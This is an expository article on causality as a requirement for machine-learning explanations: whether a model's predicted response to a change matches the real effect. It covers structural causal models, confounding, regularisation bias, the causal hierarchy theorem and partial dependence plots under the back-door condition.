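# Causality as a Requirement on Explanations: Does a Model's Predicted Response to a Change Match the Real System?

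## What the requirement says and the terms it needs

A machine-learning model is a program fitted to past cases to predict an outcome from a set of inputs. Researchers in interpretable machine learning look for ways to explain these predictions to people, and causality is one of the properties they ask for. It requires that if changing an input changes the model's prediction, changing the corresponding thing in the world should change the outcome in the same way. Many accurate models fail this requirement. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of yellow fingertips, which may help to predict gum disease because smokers have them. If a smoker scrubbed off the stain, a model that uses fingertip colour would predict healthier gums, but the gums would stay the same, although quitting smoking might improve them.

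*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines causality as the requirement that a "predicted change in output due to a perturbation" also happens "in the real system". A perturbation is a change that somebody makes to one or more inputs, or to an internal state, of a model or of a real system. The paper lists causality among the things people want from machine learning besides accurate predictions, alongside fairness, privacy, reliability, robustness, usability and trust, but gives no formula or test for it. Researchers had already formalised fairness and privacy, but many of the other properties still lacked a definition, and Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed that explanations could help people check qualitatively whether such a property holds. As an example, they note that a feasible explanation can fail to match any causal structure, which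 exposes a potential concern. A causally wrong explanation can therefore still be useful. If it shows a dentist that a model relies on fingertip colour, the dentist learns something about the model and knows that treating fingertips would not help.

A year earlier, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) had listed causality with a more modest aim. Models are trained only to find associations, yet researchers use them to form hypotheses about the natural world. For example, a simple regression might show a strong link between thalidomide and birth defects. The link may not be causal, since an unobserved variable could cause both. Researchers hope that interpreting the model will suggest hypotheses for scientists to test by experiment, so a model can be useful even if some of those hypotheses fail. Doshi-Velez and Kim's wording is stricter because it requires the predicted change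 to happen, so a measurement can refute the prediction.

### The requirement as an equation

Write f for the model, x for an input and x' for the same input after a perturbation. The *model response* is f(x') − f(x), and anyone who can run the model twice can compute it. The *real effect* is

E[Y | do(X = x')] − E[Y | do(X = x)],

where Y is the actual outcome, E is an average, and do(X = x) is an *intervention*: somebody sets X to x from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The requirement is that the two agree:

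f(x') − f(x) = E[Y | do(X = x')] − E[Y | do(X = x)],

give or take whatever error the application can bear. The right-hand side is a standard quantity. When X is either 0 or 1, it is the average causal effect that Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, define in their survey. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, compute a version of it for every column of a data table, comparing a value one standard deviation above the column's mean with a value one below.

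The equation compares a model response for a single case with a real effect averaged over a population, so a fair comparison must either average the model responses over the same population or restrict the real effect to people who resemble the case. The equation also leaves open what happens to the other inputs. Editing one cell of a patient's record leaves the other cells unchanged, but when a patient starts exercising, other measurements will probably change too. Finally, the equation compares a change in a prediction with a change in an outcome, which are easy to confuse. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) uses Ŷ for the predicted outcome and Y for the actual one. Suppressing a patient's symptoms can change Ŷ without affecting the disease that causes them.

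In practice, people often see an explanation of f rather than f itself. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe two links between such an explanation and the world. The explanation approximates the model, and the model approximates the phenomenon. *Faithfulness* is agreement between the explanation and what the model computes, regardless of what is true of the world. It differs from plausibility, because a fluent and persuasive explanation may still miss the computation that produced the output (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). For the link from model to world, Oh and Jin ask whether the model's predictions match the phenomenon's outcomes. This is a weaker requirement than the equation, since a model can match every recorded outcome and still respond wrongly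 to a change.

Either link can fail while the other holds. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists typical misreadings of *feature attributions*, which are scores for how much each input contributed to a prediction. One misreading is that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score. This is a claim about the model, so if it is false, the link from explanation to model has failed. Another is that a higher-scoring input matters more for the underlying phenomenon, where the failure is in the link from model to world. Both misreadings have appeared in published applied papers, and no standard attribution method supports either without strong extra assumptions. A better attribution method could fix the first mistake but not the second, because in the second the model itself is a wrong guide to the phenomenon.

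### Which system is the real one

Doshi-Velez and Kim do not define "real system", and elsewhere in their paper "system" mostly means the machine-learning system. The phrase could mean three things, and one of Lipton's cases, taken from work by Caruana and colleagues, shows how much they differ. A model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. In the data, those patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively.

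On the most natural reading, the real system is the process that produces the outcome, which here consists of the patients, the infection and the care. The model may be right about this process. Patients with asthma get more intensive care, and that care lowers their risk, so as long as hospitals keep treating them this way, having asthma could well lower a patient's risk. It would be a mistake to conclude that these patients need less care.

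The real system can also be that same process after the model is put to use. If a hospital uses the score to decide who gets treated first, asthma patients lose the aggressive treatment that made their risk low, and the prediction fails because the hospital acted on it. Y in the equation must then come from the altered process, and the training data contain no examples of that process.

The real system can also be the model itself. If we change the asthma entry in a patient's record from "no" to "yes" and run the model again, the predicted risk drops. An explanation that predicts this drop meets the requirement, regardless of what asthma does to lungs, so the requirement becomes a form of faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines this version precisely as "agreement", which requires the change in output that an attribution implies to be within a fixed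 tolerance of the change observed when the altered input is run through the model. Perturbations can also be made to a network's internal components, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the same causal vocabulary to them.

### Structural causal models and Pearl's three levels

The do() notation belongs to the theory of *structural causal models*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop. Such a model has one equation per variable, stating how the variable's direct causes and some noise produce it. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write the equation as X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i), where PA_i are the direct causes of X_i (its "parents"), U_i is the noise, and f_i is the mechanism (distinct from the predictive model f). The sign := marks an assignment,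 so the equation runs from causes to effect and cannot be reversed. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal diagram.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The gas level equals the knob setting, from 0 to 3, provided the gas is connected. The flame equals the gas level, provided someone presses the igniter. The meat, once on the grill, cooks according to the flame. With the knob at 3, the meat comes out well done. To represent an intervention that sets the flame to 1, for example with kerosene and a match, one replaces the flame's equation with "flame = 1" and leaves the other equations as they are. Solving the equations again gives rare meat but a gas level that is still 3, because intervening on a variable changes its effects and not its causes.

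Suppose someone fits a model to predict the gas level from the flame on a grill whose igniter is always pressed. The model f(flame) = flame never makes an error. If its input drops from 3 to 1, its output falls by 2, but intervening to lower the real flame by the same amount leaves the gas level unchanged. Collecting more records of ordinary use would never reveal this discrepancy, because in ordinary use the flame changes only when the gas does.

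Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions of this kind into three levels, all of which the heart patients of Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate. *Association*, written P(y | x), is about what we can infer from one observation about another, such as how likely heart failure is given a patient's blood pressure. *Intervention*, P(y | do(x)), is about the result of acting, such as how that probability would change if a doctor persuaded the patient to exercise. A *counterfactual* question, P(y_x | x', y') in Pearl's notation, is about how a case with a known outcome would have turned out if something had been different, such as whether a patient who suffered heart failure would have avoided it by starting to exercise a year earlier.

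Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Pearl argues that a shop cannot tell from its sales records what would happen if it doubled a price, since customers may react differently from the way they did when earlier prices rose for other reasons. For a model fitted to ordinary records, the model response is a quantity from the level of association, and the requirement sets it equal to a quantity from the level of intervention. Connecting the two requires an experiment or some assumption about causes. Moraffah and colleagues apply the levels to explanations and place traditional interpretability methods mainly on the lowest.

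### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Many mistakes about causes involve a variable in one of three positions in a causal diagram. A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither causes the other. In an invented study by Bashir and colleagues, people with more bookshelves have healthier gums, because a higher socioeconomic position tends to bring both books and dental care. A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause acts on its effect. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* (Glymour, 2026) gives the example of exercise, which lowers the risk of a heart attack partly by lowering cholesterol. An analyst who holds cholesterol fixed will therefore underestimate the benefit of exercise. A *collider* is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed can make unrelated causes correlate. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, testing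 went mostly to healthcare workers and the severely ill, so among people tested, working in healthcare seemed to protect against severe disease.

Flaxman and colleagues put features in such positions in five small simulated systems. They compared how heavily a predictive model relied on a feature, as measured by a common attribution score, with whether intervening on that feature would change the outcome Y.

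| Position of the feature | Model leans on it | Changing it changes Y |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause of Y | yes | yes |
| Mediator between another feature and Y | yes | yes |
| Cause that acts on Y only through that mediator | no | yes |
| Shares a cause with Y, and the model also sees that cause | no | no |
| Effect of Y | yes | no |
| Collider, caused by Y and by another feature | yes | no |

An effect of Y can be an excellent predictor of Y, but changing it does not change Y. The reverse mismatch occurs with the cause that acts through a mediator. Changing this cause changes Y, but the model does not use it because it adds nothing to the prediction once the mediator is among the inputs. These are simple diagrams with known answers, built to make the contrast visible, and they provide little evidence about how often real data look like this.

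### Accuracy, reliability and robustness are different properties

A model can be accurate on new data and still fail the requirement, as the grill example shows. The usual guarantee of accuracy covers new cases from the same distribution as the training cases, and an intervention breaks that condition. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example that boxers seldom wear glasses, so knowing that someone boxes helps predict their eyesight. But boxing classes will not improve anyone's vision, and someone who boxes because they were sent to classes is not a typical boxer.

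Reliability and robustness are closer to the causal requirement. Doshi-Velez and Kim define them as maintaining a level of performance when parameters or inputs vary. Robustness and the causal requirement both concern a model's response to perturbations, but the ideal response differs. Robustness tests often add blur or noise to a photograph, which doesn't change the right answer, so ideally the model's output shouldn't change either. Under the causal requirement, the perturbation represents a change in the world, and the model's prediction should ideally change as the real outcome would. The two properties are still related. Pearl holds that robustness to a changed environment itself requires a causal model, because associations alone cannot identify which mechanisms have changed.

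Testing a model on data from other sources catches some failures. Oh and Jin discuss networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an image, which happened to differ between the sources of positive and negative cases. At new hospitals, where the markers no longer matched the diagnosis in this way, the networks lost about half their performance. Reliance on how the patient is positioned may be harder to catch, because part of the positioning had the same relation to the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets. If such a relation held in every population available for testing, a model that reads positioning and a model that reads disease would make identical predictions on all the available data, so their validation scores would be identical too. Distinguishing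 them would require an intervention, such as deliberately positioning a sick patient like a healthy one.

Diagnosis also shows that failing the requirement is not always a fault. Even the network that reads only the shadow of disease on the lung has a model response with no matching real effect, because erasing the shadow from the image does not cure the patient. This is harmless while the model is used only for diagnosis, but it becomes a problem when somebody assumes that the model's inputs are things to treat. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation must match the real system in every use. *Position* (2026) is at one end of this dispute, holding that complete and accurate answers to the core questions of explainable AI require the true structural causal model of the process.

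## Why an accurate model can be wrong about the effect of a change

Most predictive models learn by minimising an average error over past cases. Suppose the error is the squared difference between the outcome Y and a prediction g(X), and write m(x) = E[Y | X = x] for the average outcome among cases whose input happens to be x. The average error of any predictor g then splits into two parts:

E[(Y − g(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − g(X))²].

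The first part comes from variation in Y that X does not account for, so no choice of g affects it. The second part is zero when g equals m, so m is the best possible predictor, and better algorithms or more data only bring a model closer to it. The causal requirement concerns a different function, E[Y | do(X = x)], the average outcome when somebody sets the input to x. Training does not use this function, so even a perfect predictor meets the requirement only if m and E[Y | do(X = x)] change by the same amount when x changes.

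Even with simple models, people often mistake a change in the prediction for a change in the real system. A regression coefficient is the change in our prediction of Y when one input changes and the others stay fixed. Wasserman (2014), in *Discussion*, a comment on a paper about regression, complains that many textbooks describe it as the change in Y itself. He expects most users to go on reading coefficients causally, however many warnings statisticians give.

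### Three worlds with the same data

Suppose a dataset has one input X and one outcome Y, which are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, Var X = 2, Var Y = 5 and Cov(X, Y) = 2. At least three causal systems could have produced these data. In world A, a hidden variable U with variance 1 causes both X and Y. In world B, X causes Y, and in world C, Y causes X. All the noise terms are Gaussian and independent of everything else.

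| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | X = U + noise (variance 1); Y = 2U + noise (variance 1) | X has variance 2; Y = X + noise (variance 3) | Y has variance 5; X = 0.4Y + noise (variance 1.2) |
| Var X | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | 0.4² × 5 + 1.2 = 2 |
| Var Y | 2² × 1 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 5 |
| Cov(X, Y) | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0.4 × 5 = 2 |
| Slope of the best predictor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
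| Change in Y if somebody raises X by one | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The means, variances and covariance determine a Gaussian distribution, so the three worlds generate data with the same distribution. The best predictor has slope Cov(X, Y) / Var X = 2/2 = 1, so it is f(x) = x. Its average squared error is 5 − 2²/2 = 3 in every world. Nobody could tell the worlds apart by collecting more cases or testing the model on new ones, because any pattern in the records is equally likely in all three.

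The difference appears when somebody sets X to 3. The model then predicts an outcome of 3. In world B the outcome does average 3, and the squared error stays at 3. In worlds A and C the outcome still averages 0 with variance 5, so the squared error rises to 5 + 3² = 14. This experiment would identify world B but not distinguish A from C. That would require changing Y, since raising Y by one raises X by 0.4 in world C and doesn't change X in world A.

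### Where the gap comes from

World A is a case of hidden confounding, which can reverse the sign of an effect. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe an invented disease to which a quarter of patients are naturally resistant. Nearly all resistant patients have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors usually give a drug to patients with high blood pressure and seldom to others. Among patients who take the drug, all the resistant ones survive and all the others die.

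Out of every 1,000 patients, 290 take the drug, and 215 of them (74%) survive. Only 32% of the other 710 survive. A model whose only input is whether a patient takes the drug would therefore predict that taking it raises the chance of survival by 42 percentage points. But if everybody took the drug, only the 25% of patients who are resistant would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it, so the drug actually lowers the survival rate by 15 points. The model gets the effect wrong because about three quarters of the patients who take the drug are resistant, compared with a quarter of all patients.

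*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, gives a business example of a similar reversal. They simulated 10,000 subscribers to a product and trained XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, to predict who would renew. Salespeople gave larger discounts to customers who seemed to need the product less, but the model's inputs did not include this need. The model predicted fewer renewals at higher discounts, although discounts slightly raised the chance of renewal in the simulation.

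The gap can also arise when an input is an effect of the outcome, as in world C. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives an example in which a student's grade equals α + β × (hours studied) plus noise, so one more hour of study raises the grade by β on average. A teacher who knows only the grades can run the regression the other way to estimate how long each student studied. The estimates may be accurate, but giving a student a few extra points doesn't change how long she studied.

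Other inputs are proxies, which carry information about a cause that nobody recorded. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, use the weather as an example. Today's weather affects tomorrow's, but a forecaster may only know whether the ground is wet. Wet ground then helps to predict rain tomorrow, although hosing down the street will not bring rain. This is hidden confounding again, with today's weather as the common cause. The forecaster has no reason to drop the proxy, because the forecast would get worse. An input can also improve predictions only by cancelling noise in another input, and is then called a suppressor variable.

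These problems all involve an input that is missing or that is affected by the outcome. Regularisation, a penalty on complicated models that keeps them from fitting noise, can make a model wrong about the effect of a change even when its inputs include every relevant cause. In the subscriber simulation, advertising had no effect on renewals, but the company spent more on advertising to customers who used the product heavily or had recently upgraded. Heavy use and recent upgrades both affect renewals, and both were inputs. The model still gave advertising a positive effect, because relying on one input that summarises several causes makes a model simpler.

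Suppose two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the outcome is always set equal to the first input. Ridge regression, a common regularised method, chooses slopes b₁ and b₂ to minimise the average squared error plus λ(b₁² + b₂²). Because the slopes are squared, the penalty is smaller for two moderate slopes than for one large one. With λ = 0.1, the solution is b₁ = 0.725 and b₂ = 0.225. The model predicts well, with a squared error of only about 1.5% of the outcome's variance. But it predicts that raising the second input by 1 will raise the outcome by 0.225, when it would have no effect, and it understates the effect of the first input by more than a quarter.

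Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, call this "causal spillover" and compared how much of it several methods show. They also used two inputs with correlation 0.9, only one of which affected the outcome, and repeated the simulation 500 times with 1,000 cases each. Random forests showed the most spillover. They average many decision trees and leave out some inputs at random while growing each tree, so the correlated input sometimes replaces the true cause. Regularised linear regression and boosted trees showed less spillover. A neural network without regularisation was nearly unbiased, but with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, it showed biases like those of the other methods. Since people usually train neural networks with some regularisation, the nearly unbiased result may not hold in practice.

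The lasso, a related method, sets many slopes to exactly zero, which drops those inputs from the model. According to *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016), it selects inputs by how well they predict the outcome, so its coefficients generally should not be interpreted as causal effects. It can omit a confounder that predicts the outcome only weakly but is closely tied to the treatment. The supplementary appendix to *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls* (2013) explains that the resulting bias can be large relative to sampling error, even when the confounder's coefficient in the equation for the treatment is small. The remedy is to run the lasso twice, once to find inputs that predict the outcome and once to find those that predict the treatment, and then adjust for both groups.

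Choosing the most accurate model can mean rejecting the one that estimates causal effects correctly. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (2022), a review for ecologists, includes a simulation in which X raises Y by 0.5 per unit, while a confounder raises X by 1.0 and lowers Y by 1.5. Among four models fitted to 20 cases, the true causal model estimated the effects correctly but had the largest prediction error, because adjusting for the confounder made its estimates less certain. A sample of 20 cases is an extreme setting, and the extra uncertainty shrinks with more data.

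Regularisation can also move a model closer to the truth. *Causal Regularization* (2019) considers a simplified setting with unknown common causes and shows that strong regularisation raises the chance that a regression contains some causal truth. The three worlds suggest why. A penalty that shrinks the slope from 1 to 0.5 brings the model closer to the real effect in worlds A and C, but takes it further away in world B. The data cannot reveal which world is the real one, so they cannot show whether the penalty helps. The paper also warns against treating its result as permission to infer causes blindly by regularising strongly.

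### The causal hierarchy theorem

The three worlds illustrate a general result, the *causal hierarchy theorem* of Bareinboim and colleagues. For almost every structural causal model, Pearl's levels of association, intervention and counterfactuals remain distinct. Association and intervention are distinct for every model, because there is always another model that gives the observed variables the same joint distribution but differs in the effect of some intervention. The only exceptions to the theorem are models for which experiments could settle every counterfactual question. The probability of drawing such a model at random from any smooth distribution over models is zero.

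The proof for association and intervention has two cases. If some of the observed variables depend on each other, a rival model can produce the same data using a single hidden variable that determines every observed variable, with no observed variable affecting any other. If the observed variables are all independent, one can add an effect that does not change the data.

Bareinboim and colleagues show how such an effect can stay hidden, using an example with two fair coin flips for each patient. Patients get a treatment only if their two coins match, and without treatment they recover only if the first coin shows heads. The treatment would also cure patients whose first coin shows tails and whose second shows heads, but they never receive it because their coins do not match. The records therefore show no correlation between treatment and recovery. Yet treating everybody would raise the recovery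 rate from 1/2 to 3/4, so a lack of correlation does not prove that a treatment has no effect.

The theorem assumes only that there are finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many values, and that no variable is its own indirect cause. It allows hidden common causes. The Gaussian worlds don't meet these conditions because their variables are continuous, but they show the same thing directly. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) sums up the theorem's lesson with an old saying, "no causes in, no causes out", and gives a topological version of the theorem.

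Causal inference from observational data is still possible. The theorem concerns what follows from data alone, and Bareinboim and colleagues stress that a partly known causal diagram often supplies what is missing. Data alone can also narrow the range of possible effects without determining the exact effect. In the drug example, if everybody took the drug, the 215 treated survivors would still survive and the 75 treated patients who died would still die. The records do not show how the other 710 would fare with the drug, so universal treatment would leave between 215 and 925 survivors per 1,000. By the same reasoning, between 227 and 517 would survive if nobody took the drug. The effect could be anything from 302 fewer survivors to 698 more. For a yes-or-no treatment and a yes-or-no outcome, a range calculated this way always includes zero, so determining even the sign of the effect requires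 further assumptions.

### When more data close the gap

Adding cases of the same kind does not help a learner choose between causal models if the combinations of values that would distinguish them never occur. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds for every learning method. Among the causal models that fit the data perfectly, some two disagree most often about interventions. In the worst case, the learner's error rate about interventions is at least half the rate at which those two disagree, however many cases are added.

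They also show the problem in image recognition. They trained networks on 60,000 images of three coloured digits in which each digit's hue was correlated with its size. The networks made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers disagreed with labels based on the digits' shapes 26% of the time, as often as labels based on hue alone would have.

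Adding inputs can help if the right ones are available. In the drug example, suppose the model also uses blood pressure. Among patients with high blood pressure, the drug raises survival from 70% to 100%. Among the others, it lowers survival from 31% to 2%. Since 23.75% of patients have high blood pressure, the weighted averages are 25% survival with the drug and 40% without it, which match the results of the two interventions. Adjusting for blood pressure works even though nobody recorded resistance, because doctors decide who gets the drug by blood pressure and otherwise at random. Pearl's back-door condition is a general test of whether adjusting for a set of variables gives the correct effect of an intervention.

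In the subscriber simulation, adjusting for confounders worked for advertising but not for discounts. Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning, which predicts both the suspected cause and the outcome from the other inputs, then checks whether the parts it couldn't predict are related. The confounders for advertising were all among the inputs, and the method correctly found no evidence of an effect. For discounts, it still estimated a large negative effect because the data didn't include customers' need for the product.

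Adding an input can make a model's estimate of an effect less accurate. In the same simulation, sales calls led to other interactions with customers, which in turn raised renewals. A model with both inputs attributed much of the effect of sales calls to the interactions, and a model with sales calls alone estimated the effect more accurately. Pichler and Hartig simulated a study of lung cancer in which lung volume was a collider. Models that included lung volume alongside smoking and diet predicted better than models without it in the observational data, but worse in a simulated randomised trial. Similarly, Lipton notes that the association between flu vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Choosing a model's inputs therefore takes causal knowledge, and accuracy on ordinary data is a poor substitute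 for it.

Randomisation removes the need to know the confounders. If somebody assigns X at random, E[Y | X = x] equals E[Y | do(X = x)], and an ordinary predictor with X as its only input estimates the real effect. Occasionally a variable is unrelated to the other causes of the outcome even though nobody randomised it. This was true of the state of the regional economy in the subscriber simulation, and XGBoost estimated its effect on renewal well.

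Data from several environments, such as countries or laboratories, are a partial substitute for an experiment. Suppose a disturbance in a second environment adds variance 2 to X and directly affects nothing else. In world B, the slope of the best predictor stays at 1. In worlds A and C, Var X rises to 4 while the covariance stays at 2, so the slope falls to 0.5. An analyst with data from both environments could therefore recognise world B.

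Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned this idea into a method in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. For every set of inputs, they test whether the distribution of Y given those inputs is the same in all environments, then keep only the inputs that belong to every set that passes. With tests at the 5% level, there is at least a 95% chance that every input kept is a direct cause of Y.

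This guarantee allows the environments to change the inputs, but not to act directly on Y or change how Y responds to its causes. If Y is death from pneumonia, a hospital that starts treating asthma patients differently breaks this condition. Peters and colleagues also mainly assume that no hidden variable influences both the inputs and Y. The environments must also differ in a useful way. If they are all identical and the data are Gaussian, every set of inputs passes the test, so the method makes no false discoveries but also identifies no causes. Bühlmann (2018) says in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* that finding all the direct causes typically takes many environments, or specific assumptions about the shape of the equations or the noise. Merely pooling data from many hospitals therefore guarantees little, as the chest X-ray networks that relied on patient positioning showed.

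*Position: Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) argues instead that ordinary probability theory is enough for causal questions, provided that one writes down the joint distribution of everything relevant to the problem. This is compatible with the three worlds. There, "everything" has to include the value Y would take after somebody sets X, and the analyst must assume world A, B or C, or something like them, to connect that value with the recorded data. The analyst can express this assumption in probability theory but cannot get it from the records of X and Y.

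Where experiments are possible, they can be chosen to settle what the data leave open. The procedure of Khanzadeh and colleagues starts from a list of causal models that all fit the observations. It repeatedly picks an intervention for which the remaining models predict different results, carries it out on the real system and discards the models whose predictions were wrong. It stops when the remaining models make the same predictions for every permitted intervention. These predictions are certain to be correct only if the original list included the true model of the system.

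## When a model's response curve can be read as a real effect

A response curve shows how a model's prediction changes as one input changes. The best-known kind is the *partial dependence plot*, which the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001. To draw one for blood pressure, an analyst sets blood pressure to 120 in every patient's record, leaves the other entries alone, runs the model on all the edited records and averages the predictions. Repeating this for other values gives a curve. Write x for the value of the chosen input X, C for all the other inputs and cᵢ for their values in record i. The height of the curve at x is

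PD(x) = E_C[f(x, C)] ≈ (1/n) Σ f(x, cᵢ).

Plotting f(x, cᵢ) against x for each record gives *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curves, and the partial dependence plot is their average. The difference in height between two points on the plot is the model's response to a change in x, averaged over a population, so it can be compared directly with the average real effect of the same change.

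In the drug example of the previous section, the two agree. If a model predicts survival accurately from the drug and blood pressure, its plot gives the adjusted survival rates, 25% with the drug and 40% without it, because the plot uses the same mix of blood pressures in both cases.

### The back-door condition

Zhao and Hastie noticed that the partial dependence formula has the same form as one that Pearl published in 1993 for calculating the effect of an intervention from ordinary records:

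E[Y | do(X = x)] = E_C[ E[Y | X = x, C] ].

Both formulas average over the distribution of C in the whole population, not only the cases where X = x. This is the right average for an intervention, because setting X from outside removes its dependence on C. If f is the best possible predictor, E[Y | X, C], the two formulas give the same number.

Pearl's formula holds if C meets the *back-door condition*. A path in a causal diagram is any sequence of connected arrows, whichever way they point, and a back-door path from X to Y is one that starts with an arrow into X. The condition has two parts:

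1. C contains no effect of X, direct or indirect. In symbols, C ∩ De(X) = ∅, where De(X) is the set of X's descendants in the diagram.
2. C blocks every back-door path from X to Y. In symbols, (X ⊥ Y | C) in the diagram that remains after deleting all arrows out of X.

C blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of a chain A → B → D or a fork A ← B → D on that path. C also blocks a path that has a collider A → B ← D, as long as C contains neither B nor any effect of B.

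Adding a variable to C can block one path and open another. Suppose A causes both X and Y, so that X ← A → Y is a back-door path, and the diagram also contains the path X ← B → A ← D → Y. Adding A to C blocks the short path but opens the long one, because A is a collider there. C must therefore also contain B or D.

For a partial dependence plot, C is every other input of the model, and people usually choose those inputs for accuracy. Zhao and Hastie therefore say that a causal reading needs a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of the subject to draw a causal diagram and check the condition, and a suitable plot. They also warn that such plots suggest causal hypotheses but do not replace an experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

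"Predicts well" has to mean more than a low average error on real records. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, show that if an analyst draws the curve from data not used in training, its systematic error at x is the model's systematic error averaged over C. This average is taken over the edited records, where a model can be inaccurate even if it is accurate on real ones. The ridge regression in the previous section, with its two closely correlated inputs, is an example. Because the model is linear, each input's curve is a straight line whose slope is that input's coefficient. The input that has no effect gets a positive coefficient, so its curve slopes upward. If neither input causes the other, the back-door condition holds here, and the error comes entirely from the model.

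### Air pollution and house prices in Boston

Zhao and Hastie tried this on data from 506 areas in and around Boston, which Harrison and Rubinfeld used in 1978 to estimate how much people would pay for clean air. The outcome is the median value of owner-occupied homes, and the input of interest is the concentration of nitrogen oxides in parts per 10 million. The other inputs include crime, the number of rooms, the age of the houses, distance to centres of employment and the share of poorer residents.

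They trained a random forest, a gradient boosting machine and Bayesian additive regression trees, all of which combine many decision trees. In the partial dependence plots, predicted prices hardly change with pollution until it reaches about 0.67 and then drop, although the Bayesian model's curve is odd between 0.6 and 0.7. The plots do not support Harrison and Rubinfeld's assumption that the value of a house changes smoothly with air quality. The random forest's ICE curves nearly all drop at the same point, so the predicted drop does not depend much on the other features of an area.

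Reading the drop as an effect of pollution requires assuming that pollution causes none of the other inputs and that those inputs block every back-door path. Zhao and Hastie find the first assumption quite reasonable, but say it rests on their own judgement. It is questionable because dirty air may drive richer residents away and so raise the share of poorer residents, which is one of the other inputs. They leave open whether an unrecorded confounder explains the drop. The agreement between the three models doesn't help rule one out, because all three learned from the same records and would reproduce the same confounding.

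Sometimes the order of events makes the first assumption easier to defend. Zhao and Hastie also studied 39,797 online news articles, asking whether strongly positive or negative wording in a title increases how often an article is shared. Editors usually settle the title late, so it is unlikely to affect the article's other features. The raw data suggest an effect of up to 30%, but the partial dependence plot shows no more than 10%.

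### When the other inputs include an effect of X

Suppose X causes M, M causes Y, and a model predicts Y from X and M. Let M = X + noise and Y = 2M + noise. Once M is known, X adds nothing to the prediction, so the best predictor is f(X, M) = 2M. The partial dependence plot for X is flat, but raising X by one in the real system raises Y by two. The model makes the best possible predictions, and no confounder is missing. The plot fails because it adjusts for M, an effect of X, and the back-door condition forbids adjusting for effects of X. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) call this overcontrol bias in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, and note that an input that is only an effect of M causes a weaker form of it.

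The flat plot correctly shows the *direct effect* of X, which is the change in Y when we change X and hold M fixed. The *total effect* also includes the change that passes through M, and the two effects can have opposite signs. In the Boston data, homes farther from the centres of employment tend to be worth more. Zhao and Hastie take this to be a total effect because they think the other variables are unlikely to determine an area's location. But the random forest's ICE curves fall with distance, with most of the drop very close to the centres. One explanation is that people pay more to live near work if everything else is equal, but central districts have drawbacks such as crime.

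If a hidden variable causes both M and Y, the plot for X can misstate even the direct effect. Let U be an unrecorded variable, with M = X + U + noise and Y = 2M + U + noise, where X, U and the noise in M each have variance 1. Both X and U cause M, which makes M a collider, so a high M combined with a low X suggests a high U. The best predictor is then f(X, M) = 2.5M − 0.5X. The plot for X slopes down by 0.5 per unit, but the direct effect is zero and the total effect is still +2.

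Cinelli and colleagues suggest that this structure explains a puzzle in epidemiology. Babies of mothers who smoke die more often than other babies, but among babies with a low birth weight, those whose mothers smoke die less often. Smoking lowers birth weight, and so do birth defects and malnutrition, which are more dangerous. If a small baby's mother does not smoke, one of these other causes is more likely to be responsible. A model that uses both smoking and birth weight could therefore predict a lower risk of death for a small baby if its mother smokes, even though smoking does not protect the baby.

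An input with no effect can also appear to matter. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine patients who ignore their doctor's instructions and eat breakfast before a blood glucose test. Glucose is 85 + 0.4 × (grams of carbohydrate eaten) + 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast does not affect whether a patient has diabetes. But if a patient's glucose is 135, the best predictor gives a 66% chance of diabetes after 60 grams of carbohydrate and less than 2% after 90 grams, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. The partial dependence plot and every ICE curve therefore fall as carbohydrate increases. Anyone who read the plot as a real effect would wrongly conclude that large breakfasts prevent diabetes.

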